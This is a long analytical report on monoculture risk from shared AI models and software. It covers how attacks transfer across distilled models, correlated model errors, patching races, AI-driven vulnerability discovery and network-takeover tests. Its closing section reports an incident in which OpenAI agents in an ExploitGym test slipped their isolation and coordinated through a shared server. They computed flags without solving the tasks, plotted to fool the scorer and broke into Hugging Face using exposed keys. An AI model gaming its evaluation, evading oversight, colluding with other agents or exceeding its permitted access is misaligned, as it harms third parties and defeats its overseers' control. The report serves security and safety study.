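These experiments measured accidental failures. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, instead counted how many different attacks it takes to compromise a pool of models. An attack here is an altered request that makes a model give a harmful answer. Their measure, *systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR), is:

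*SAR = smallest number of attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool ÷ number of models in the pool*

Suppose a pool has four models and there are three possible attacks.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | works | works | fails | fails |
| Attack 2 | fails | works | works | fails |
| Attack 3 | fails | fails | fails | works |

An attacker needs all three attacks to compromise all four models, because only attack 1 works on A, only attack 2 on C and only attack 3 on D. SAR for the whole pool is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. Attack 1 alone compromises half the pool, so SAR at that level is 1/4, or 0.25. Four identical copies would have a SAR of 0.25 at every level, because one attack would work on all of them.

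Suppose the developers train all four models on one teacher's outputs, and attack 1 then works on C as well. Attacks 1 and 3 are now enough to compromise the whole pool, so SAR falls to 0.5. SAR would also fall to 0.5 if D became easier to fool and attacks 1 and 2 worked on it too, because those two attacks would then be enough. This could happen even if D had inherited nothing from the others. A falling SAR is therefore evidence of shared weaknesses only if the individual models haven't become much weaker.

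Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested one pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and another of eight models from five developers. They used 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer was harmful. They tested each pool before any distillation, after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further distillation from Anthropic's Claude.

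| Average number of attacks needed | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1, then Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number of attacks fell after each round of distillation, but by different amounts. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the drop in the pool of eight, and distillation from Claude for most of it in the pool of six. Neither teacher was consistently worse, so the results don't support blaming a particular company.

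The original pool of eight models also provides some of the best evidence that attacks often fail to transfer. Compromising all eight took an average of 5.4 attacks, when it would have taken close to one if a single attack usually worked on every developer's model. Even after both rounds of distillation, it took nearly four. Some attacks do transfer, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks carried over between models with safety training. Compromising only half the models took just two attacks on average, even before distillation.

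Part of the decline may come from each model becoming easier to attack. In a third pool, of ten small language models, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 lowered SAR by 15.0% when the target was 85% of the models. The models' individual resistance to attack also fell, but only by 5.3%. A simpler experiment better separates shared weakness from individual weakness. The researchers trained 20 programs of varied design to recognise handwritten digits, then trained them further on one teacher's labels. Afterwards it took substantially fewer attacks to compromise 85% of the programs, although each program was about as hard to attack as before. Some of the increase in shared weakness therefore seems to be real, at least for image recognition.

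The results for language models have several limits. The researchers tested only open models and had full access to their weights, which an outsider attacking a hosted model doesn't have. The six original models in one pool had received no safety training, so some may have escaped an attack because they answered badly, not because they refused. A SAR of 1, the maximum, can mean either that every model in a pool needed its own attack or that the attacks never reached the target share. The researchers also compared each pool with its own earlier state, which can't fully separate the effect of a common teacher from that of additional training.

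HarmBench also only tests whether a model will give a harmful answer. An attacker who wants to make an email assistant forward a company's files needs a different kind of exploit, and SAR for such exploits could be higher or lower.

### Abler models make more of the same mistakes

There is much more evidence about ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm ranking. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%.

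Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated AI models would give the same wrong answer more often than random guessers. Comparing pairs of models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with chance. In the researchers' statistical model of the Helm data, when two AI models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate is about 62% if both come from the same company, and about 74% if they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. By these estimates, a buyer would learn more about shared errors from the models' accuracy than from which companies made them.

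On Hugging Face, a shared maker or design mattered more. Having the same maker added about seven percentage points to the overlap between two models, and having the same underlying design added another eight. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added only about five. Choosing models from two different companies therefore helps, but it removes only a small part of the overlap.

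Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy:

*similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer 91% of the time. Independent models of that accuracy would agree about 81% of the time, so the similarity is roughly 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

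Some of this trend could come from mistakes in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models may all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Tests without a fixed answer key are therefore a useful check.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios that varied the share's real value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and real value, then checked whether the rest was correlated across models. Among the 21 pairs of models, more capable pairs behaved more alike. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the measure of capability, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

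That last result rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of the provider. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and did find such an effect on both sets of multiple-choice questions, though not in a smaller test in which 20 models rated job applicants.

Ross and colleagues also estimated how much it would help to average the decisions of many models. If σ² is the variance of one model's unexplained trading and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance for *N* models is:

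*(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. With their figures, the variance for one model was 0.021, and averaging any number of similar models could remove at most about half of it, leaving at least 0.010.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to judge whether models fail independently than checking which company made them. They cite Kim, Goel and their colleagues for the claim that provider labels are weak proxies, and did not test the labels themselves. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the texts using a file-compression program. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After allowing for how often each character appeared, they used the remaining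 similarity to predict which models would fail together on ten other tests.

Pairs of models with the least similar writing failed together about half as much as those with the most similar writing, on a scale that adjusts for chance and for tempting wrong answers. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared failure in this way. The method is attractive because a customer could apply it to hosted models without seeing their weights. But once the researchers accounted for ability and meaning, the average correlation was only −0.216, which explains about 5% of the variation. The method may therefore help a buyer choose between candidates, but it can't be used to establish that two models are independent.

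### People as an independent check

A company could also get independent judgment from people, provided they don't simply adopt the models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked for the probability of each event. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

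The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would both be off by the same amount in the same direction each time. So part of the correlation comes from the outcomes, which are the same for every model.

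Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning what was going to happen. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts. Ordinary office workers may be quicker to trust a chatbot.

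Even before ChatGPT, human errors across five subjects followed a pattern similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but if he is right, a human reviewer might miss some of the same things as the model even without having used it.

### Why shared mistakes don't prove shared exploits

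Two models can give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question because neither learned the relevant fact. An exploit, however, usually has to overcome defences that developers trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests or ignoring instructions hidden in an email. Developers may train these defences differently even if their models learned chemistry from the same websites. An attacker may also tailor an input to one model's weights, and that input may fail on another model that shares many of the same factual errors.

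Conversely, two models might rarely make the same mistakes on tests but still share an exploitable flaw. Similarly, many AI-written programs shared a geometry mistake that random tests seldom triggered.

To test directly whether models that make the same mistakes also share exploits, researchers would need to measure both in the same pairs of models. Without such a test, correlated mistakes are a reason to suspect shared exploits, because both could come from overlapping data and similar training, but they don't show how many exploits the models share.

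A second experiment by Ross and colleagues more closely resembled an attack. They built simulated stock markets in which AI agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. Each market used one of three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. With ordinary news commentary, every order the agents placed moved the price towards the share's real value. The researchers then gave all the agents false commentary saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The proportion of orders that moved the price towards the real value fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. When AI agents did all the trading, prices were five to seven times further from the real value than in a market with only random traders.

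The same false story therefore misled models from two companies. But the commentary explicitly told the agents to trade on a lower value, and a human trader might also believe eight commentators who all agreed. No market mixed the models, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture would have helped. It does suggest that an attacker may not need a technical exploit for each model if they all read and trust the same source.

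### Why buyers choose the same model

Every buyer has a good reason to choose the best model available, even if everyone would be better off with more variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can happen without any attack or unexpected shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

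Suppose one of ten applicants is outstanding. Each human evaluator ranks her first half the time, and the evaluators' judgments are independent. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to put her in any of the other nine places. If both firms use human evaluators, one of them hires her about 75% of the time. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her only if it ranks her first or second, which happens about 73% of the time. Yet neither firm wants to go back to its human evaluator, because a firm whose rival uses the algorithm has a 37% chance of hiring her if it uses the algorithm too and a 33% chance if it doesn't.

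The loss in this example is small, and the theorem shows only that a loss can occur, not that it usually does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both works concern the quality of decisions under normal conditions, without an attacker, so a modest average loss doesn't rule out a disaster when somebody exploits the common system.

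The number of AI models available overstates the diversity of those in use. One Hugging Face ranking listed more than 2,000 models in 2025, but Spiro estimates that most people who consult AI depend on three to five major ones. Specialised markets can be concentrated too. Bommasani and colleagues cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which reported in 2021 that it had 700 corporate customers, including over 30% of the 100 largest American companies. A flaw in such a supplier's AI model could affect hundreds of companies that did not realise they relied on the same one.

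### Does a second vendor buy independence?

Buying from several vendors protects a company best against failures in one vendor's own systems, such as an outage, a stolen password or a bad update, because a second vendor can carry on if it doesn't rely on the same cloud platform. But companies can easily lose this benefit by buying everything through one intermediary. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through a single service, OpenRouter. If a company did the same, a problem with its OpenRouter account could cut it off from all 29.

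A second vendor probably helps a good deal against exploits, though less if both models learned from the same teacher model. The pool of eight needed an average of 5.4 attacks, which is much closer to the eight that completely independent models would need than to the one that identical copies would need. As with operating systems, this protection matters most when an attacker has to compromise both models, for example when both must approve a payment.

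A second vendor helps least when the company wants one model to catch another's ordinary mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct compared with 41%. The bias extended to similar models from other companies, so using a judge from another vendor doesn't remove it.

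Variety among vendors also gives limited help to people affected by AI decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap, but applying to more firms helped them far less than one might expect.

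A buyer who needs independent models should therefore ask each vendor whose weights its model started from and whose outputs it was trained on. The answers may be incomplete, so the buyer should also measure how often the models fail together, as Ghanem recommends for code reviewers. The tests should include tasks from the buyer's own business and inputs designed to mislead the models.

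## Can scattered defenders patch a shared flaw before it is exploited?

A flaw in widely shared software does little harm if users patch it before anyone exploits it. The race between attackers and defenders has five stages: someone finds the flaw, someone builds an exploit, the software's maker writes a patch, the maker distributes it, and each owner installs it. An attacker needs only the first two, but the defenders aren't finished until every owner has installed the patch.

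### Where uniformity saves time

Attackers and defenders both spend less time searching for flaws when everyone runs the same code. Nearly every major service that handles video uses FFmpeg, a free video-processing library. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model from Anthropic found several important flaws in FFmpeg in a few hundred runs, for roughly $10,000. If video services used 50 different libraries, searching them all in the same way would cost a defender or an attacker about $500,000.

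Although an attacker needs only one exploit for a shared flaw, defenders need to write and test only one patch. FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the flaws in version 8.1, which protects every service that installs it from those three. If the services used 50 different libraries, 50 groups of programmers would have to find and fix their own mistakes.

Running the same software helps defenders least when it comes to installing patches. A bank's servers don't get patched any sooner if a hospital runs the same software, unless the supplier can install the patch for both. Flaws in shared libraries take a further step to fix, because many owners have to wait for the maker of each product that contains the library to release a new version. This made Log4Shell hard to repair.

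### How soon attacks begin

The most quoted measure of attackers' speed is the mean time to exploit, the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. A negative value means that, on average, the first known attack came before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, puts it at about −7 days for 2025.

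A mean can't show what share of flaws attackers exploited before a patch existed. Suppose they exploited nine flaws one day after the patch and a tenth flaw 79 days before it. The mean would be −7 days, although the patch came first in nine of the ten cases. Google Cloud's conclusion that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists may be right, but it needs more support than this average.

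The choice of cases also affects the average. Google Cloud bases the report's metrics on Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks, and the skilled groups behind such attacks are more likely than ordinary criminals to have zero-days. But investigators may miss the earliest attacks, and if they do, the true average is lower than reported.

The security company Rapid7 uses a different measure, the time until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher than the median because a few flaws took far longer to be listed. Officials list a flaw only after they have evidence of an attack, so the first attack usually happens before the listing.

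All these figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, but puts the exploitation rate at only 0.8% of disclosures. When a flaw is exploited, a few days is a reasonable guess for the time before attacks begin, though attacks on wp2shell in July 2026 began about 90 minutes after the patch.

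### How long systems stay open

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report pools data from many organisations. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the report's 19 years, attackers broke into networks more often by exploiting vulnerabilities than by using stolen passwords. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI.

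Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the KEV flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to figures that the security company Eclypsium quotes from the report. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, which presumably covers only the 26% of flaws that organisations fully repaired.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion repair records collected by the security company Qualys, each covering one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after a flaw entered the KEV catalogue, 35% of the affected machines were still open to it, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% seemed unlikely ever to be repaired. If owners repaired a constant share of the remaining machines each day, the 35% figure implies that half were repaired in about 18 days.

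| Figure for 2025 | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it | the clock starts only when a scan finds the flaw |
| about 18 days | estimated time to close half of all cases after the KEV listing | attacks have usually begun before the listing |
| 43 days | median time for an organisation to repair a flaw completely | probably leaves out repairs that nobody finished |

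Qualys's records cover only machines that somebody pays to scan, so they exclude forgotten ones. The company also sells products for faster repair, so it has a reason to stress the delay. Abbasi says cases rose nearly eightfold over four years, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. But that total can rise because Qualys scans more machines or officials list more flaws, so it doesn't mean that a typical organisation has eight times as much work. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a better guide to the burden, Verizon's finding that the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier.

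Some organisations act before the official warning. Qualys's customers closed 63.7 million cases before a flaw entered the catalogue, 30% more than in the previous year. But these early closures fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of all cases, because the total grew faster.

### The race in numbers

Suppose owners patch half of the unpatched systems every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still unpatched is 0.5^(*t*/30), which is about 98% after one day, 89% after five and 50% after thirty. An attacker who needs five days to build an exploit will therefore find about nine in ten systems still unpatched.

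If automatic updates patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every day, 50% are unpatched after one day and only 3% after five. But 96% are still unpatched after 90 minutes, so even a very good update system can't do much about the first attacks on a flaw like wp2shell.

Attackers also take time to reach their victims. Let *h* be the number of days in which owners patch half of the remaining systems, and *a* the number of days in which attackers would break into half of them if nobody patched. Each open system's fate depends on whether the patch or the attacker arrives first, and the share that attackers eventually take is:

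*share of open systems lost = h ÷ (h + a)*

With *h* = 30 and *a* = 10, attackers take 75% of the systems that are open when the attack begins. If the attack begins five days after the patch, 89% of systems are still open, so attackers take about 67% of the total. If it begins seven days before the patch, attackers take 38% in that first week and then 75% of the rest, or 85% in total.

| Attack begins | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 15 days | Half patched every day |
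|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days after the patch | 67% lost | 48% lost | 0.3% lost |
| on the day of the patch | 75% lost | 60% lost | 9% lost |
| 7 days before the patch | 85% lost | 75% lost | 44% lost |

Automatic updates help a great deal if the attack comes after the patch. They help much less against a zero-day, because an update can't undo break-ins that happened before the patch was available, and an intruder who is already inside may keep access after the owner installs it.

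The bottom row is pessimistic because it assumes that attackers work as fast before the patch as after it. Attackers with a zero-day often save it for a few valuable targets, because wide use would reveal it. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, before the patch, and three more began afterwards, according to Help Net Security. The example also assumes that attackers can reach every system, but firewalls and different settings kept most earlier worms out of many machines. A worm such as Slammer, which infected most of its victims within ten minutes, spreads too fast for any of these patching speeds to help.

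### Equipment that people patch by hand

Automatic updates are unusual on *edge devices*, the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that connect an organisation to the Internet. Installing a patch often interrupts everyone's connection, so administrators wait for a quiet period. Google Cloud notes that espionage groups target these devices, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers.

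Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations had fully repaired about 54% of the exploited flaws in such equipment, with a median time of 32 days, according to SecurityWeek. That is slow, but they fully repaired only 38% of all KEV flaws that year, with the same median time. Hand-patched equipment at the edge of the network did better than average, probably because administrators knew it was in danger. The comparison doesn't show whether automatic patching works better than manual patching, since people also patch many servers by hand.

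Patching was slowest for software whose owners may not have seen any urgency. GitHub's Enterprise Server customers had patched only 12% of their servers after seven weeks. At that pace, it would take about nine months to patch half.

### What AI has changed for attackers

None of the yearly figures covers the period since 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave the model a program and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code and ran the program to check suspected flaws. If it found one, it wrote a report with a working demonstration. The researchers assigned each copy of the model to a different file so that hundreds of copies wouldn't all report the same flaw.

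One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. OpenBSD keeps a list of the pieces of data that another computer hasn't yet confirmed receiving. An attacker could send a confirmation with a number so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the number as both below the missing piece and above everything already confirmed. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way repeatedly.

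The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was well under $1,000.

The model improved even more at building exploits. Anthropic's previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when researchers repeated the experiment. Firefox's developers had already patched these flaws, so the test shows how quickly an attacker might use a published patch to build an exploit that works against people who haven't installed it. The model also found a flaw in a program that separates customers' virtual machines, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

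Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine small exploits into a complete attack. By December, other models could do this across a whole network. The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same generation as the model that found wp2shell, never did.

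In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a network after getting a foothold than that they can break in from outside.

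The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The institute considers the result a minimum because the models may be capable of more than they showed on this one network.

Taking over all 18,000 networks that the SolarWinds back door may have reached would cost about $3 million at $168 each. Real networks would often cost more, and some defenders would notice, but far fewer victims would be spared because the attackers lacked staff.

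Real attacks have so far changed less than test results have. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses in those attacks was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI to reach more of the systems that owners had left open.

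### What AI has changed for defenders

The same skills can repair software. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems worked without human help to search real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, and wrote patches for 11 of the 18, at an average cost of about $152 per task. He also says that the organisers accepted patches for 68% of the planted flaws that the systems found, but this may be a share of all 63, since 43 out of 63 rounds to 68% and no whole number out of 54 does.

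Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic itself also searched open-source software and reported flaws to the developers.

Finding flaws was much faster than checking them. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 in six months, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). At that pace, they would need almost two more years to check the rest, even if Anthropic's model found nothing new.

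VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record were marked as fixed at the start of November. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These numbers probably understate how useful the programme was. Most of the findings were still waiting for a human check, so developers couldn't have fixed them. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the public record also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and patched quietly. By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12%, far better than VulnCheck's figure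 but still low.

The company had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those issues may have been much less serious, but the contrast suggests that flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them also control the software.

Many open-source projects are run by volunteers, who have to judge every report they receive. Professional reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 early reports. But according to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. One project is a small sample, and a rejected report can still describe a real mistake that an attacker couldn't use, but a volunteer has to spend time finding that out. The Center for Internet Security attributes the closure of two bug-report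 programmes, including curl's, to this kind of review backlog.

AI can also help rule out some flaws before anyone has to race to patch them. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with the operating-system core seL4, whose verification took 20 person-years. One proof benefits everyone who uses the library, which is a strong argument for sharing well-tested code. But the proofs can be narrow. One, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size.

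### Is installation now the slowest stage?

For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, installing the patch is usually the slowest stage. A patch is often available before the KEV listing or soon after it, yet a third of the machines in Qualys's records were still vulnerable four weeks later. AI has sped up every earlier stage, but a hospital has no more nights than before when it can restart its servers to install a patch.

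Most of the delay in fixing the flaws that AI has recently found in open-source software comes before a patch is available. Human reviewers have to confirm the flaw, and the project's developers have to write or at least approve a patch. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts also see repair, not discovery, as the bottleneck. The operator of a shared service can repair it for everyone at once, so the slowest stage there is likely to be noticing the flaw.

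As developers write patches faster, more of the delay will come from installing them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. An administrator who tests every patch before installing it can't keep up with that pace. Because attackers can use AI to turn a published patch into an exploit, each patch also slightly increases the danger for anyone who installs it late.

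AI could also speed up installation by testing patches and installing them without waiting for approval, as Qualys recommends. But a hospital has much more to lose if a patch crashes its computers, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024, than an attacker does if an exploit crashes some of its targets. The NCSC's Dave Chismon has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

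### Does a head start help?

Early private access gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have an equally good model. It works best if attackers would find the same flaws, since defenders will already have patched them. Some evidence suggests they would. Carlini and colleagues had to send copies of Mythos Preview to different files to keep them from finding the same flaw repeatedly, and models from different companies often make similar mistakes. But in software with thousands of undiscovered flaws, an attacker could still find one that the defenders missed.

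The head start will probably last months. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models with freely downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cybersecurity tasks. The gap was narrower in tests up to February 2026, though the institute doesn't claim to know how soon such models will match Mythos Preview. If attackers catch up after six months, and Anthropic's reviewers can check only about 6,000 findings in that time, most of the 29,000 possible flaws will still be open.

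Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time developers have to fix a flaw before Anthropic may publish it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. EconoTimes reports that the 30-day limit will begin in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw soon anyway. But if a small project misses the deadline and Anthropic publishes the flaw, attackers would learn about it while every user is still exposed.

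Six months is long enough to patch nearly all software that updates itself. Even if owners patch only half of the remaining systems every 30 days, fewer than 2% are still vulnerable six months after the patch is released. But in Qualys's data, about 9% of cases have no realistic prospect of ever being closed, and a longer head start wouldn't change that.

It's hard to tell whether Glasswing has prevented attacks, because attackers exploit less than 1% of newly disclosed flaws anyway. VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated tools for finding flaws did, but they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous".

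After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the Internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Connecting fewer systems helps more against zero-days, because outsiders can't directly attack a machine they can't reach, whether or not its flaws are known. It won't help public websites or remote-access gateways, which have to accept connections from strangers.

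## What could a misaligned AI do with openings shared across society?

A misaligned AI could attack many organisations from outside by finding a flaw in common software or a cloud platform and exploiting it wherever it occurs. It could also already be inside, because thousands of organisations have given the same model access to their email, code or payments. In that case it could act without an exploit, so an ordinary patch would not stop it.

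### What an AI adds to an outside attack

A human attacker who wants to reach everyone has to pay for an exploit for each platform, then find skilled people to follow up each break-in. The SolarWinds intruders pursued only a tiny share of the networks open to them, partly because the work was laborious. AI makes both steps easier. One model can search several platforms at once, and its copies don't need to be recruited or trained. If the copies can communicate, each can also use what the others have learned.

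An AI acting without its developer's permission would still need computers to run those copies, and a larger attack gives defenders more to notice. The copies would also have to organise themselves, and there was little evidence about whether they could until July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

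On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without Internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

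On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages on the internal server that all the agents used to install software. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 replies and requests. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators, from the AI evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, had about 1,300 records from OpenAI of what individual agents had done, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

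The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the test's published paper, and they wrote in their reasoning that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and wrote that private data on Hugging Face might contain clues.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face access keys left exposed on the Internet. The next morning it discovered a flaw that let it read files on the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The agents reached several of Hugging Face's internal systems before the company locked them out on 13 July.

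The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for passwords, others developed exploits, and a few mainly assigned tasks. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents posted "hold" and "veto" messages to stop others from interfering with their work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

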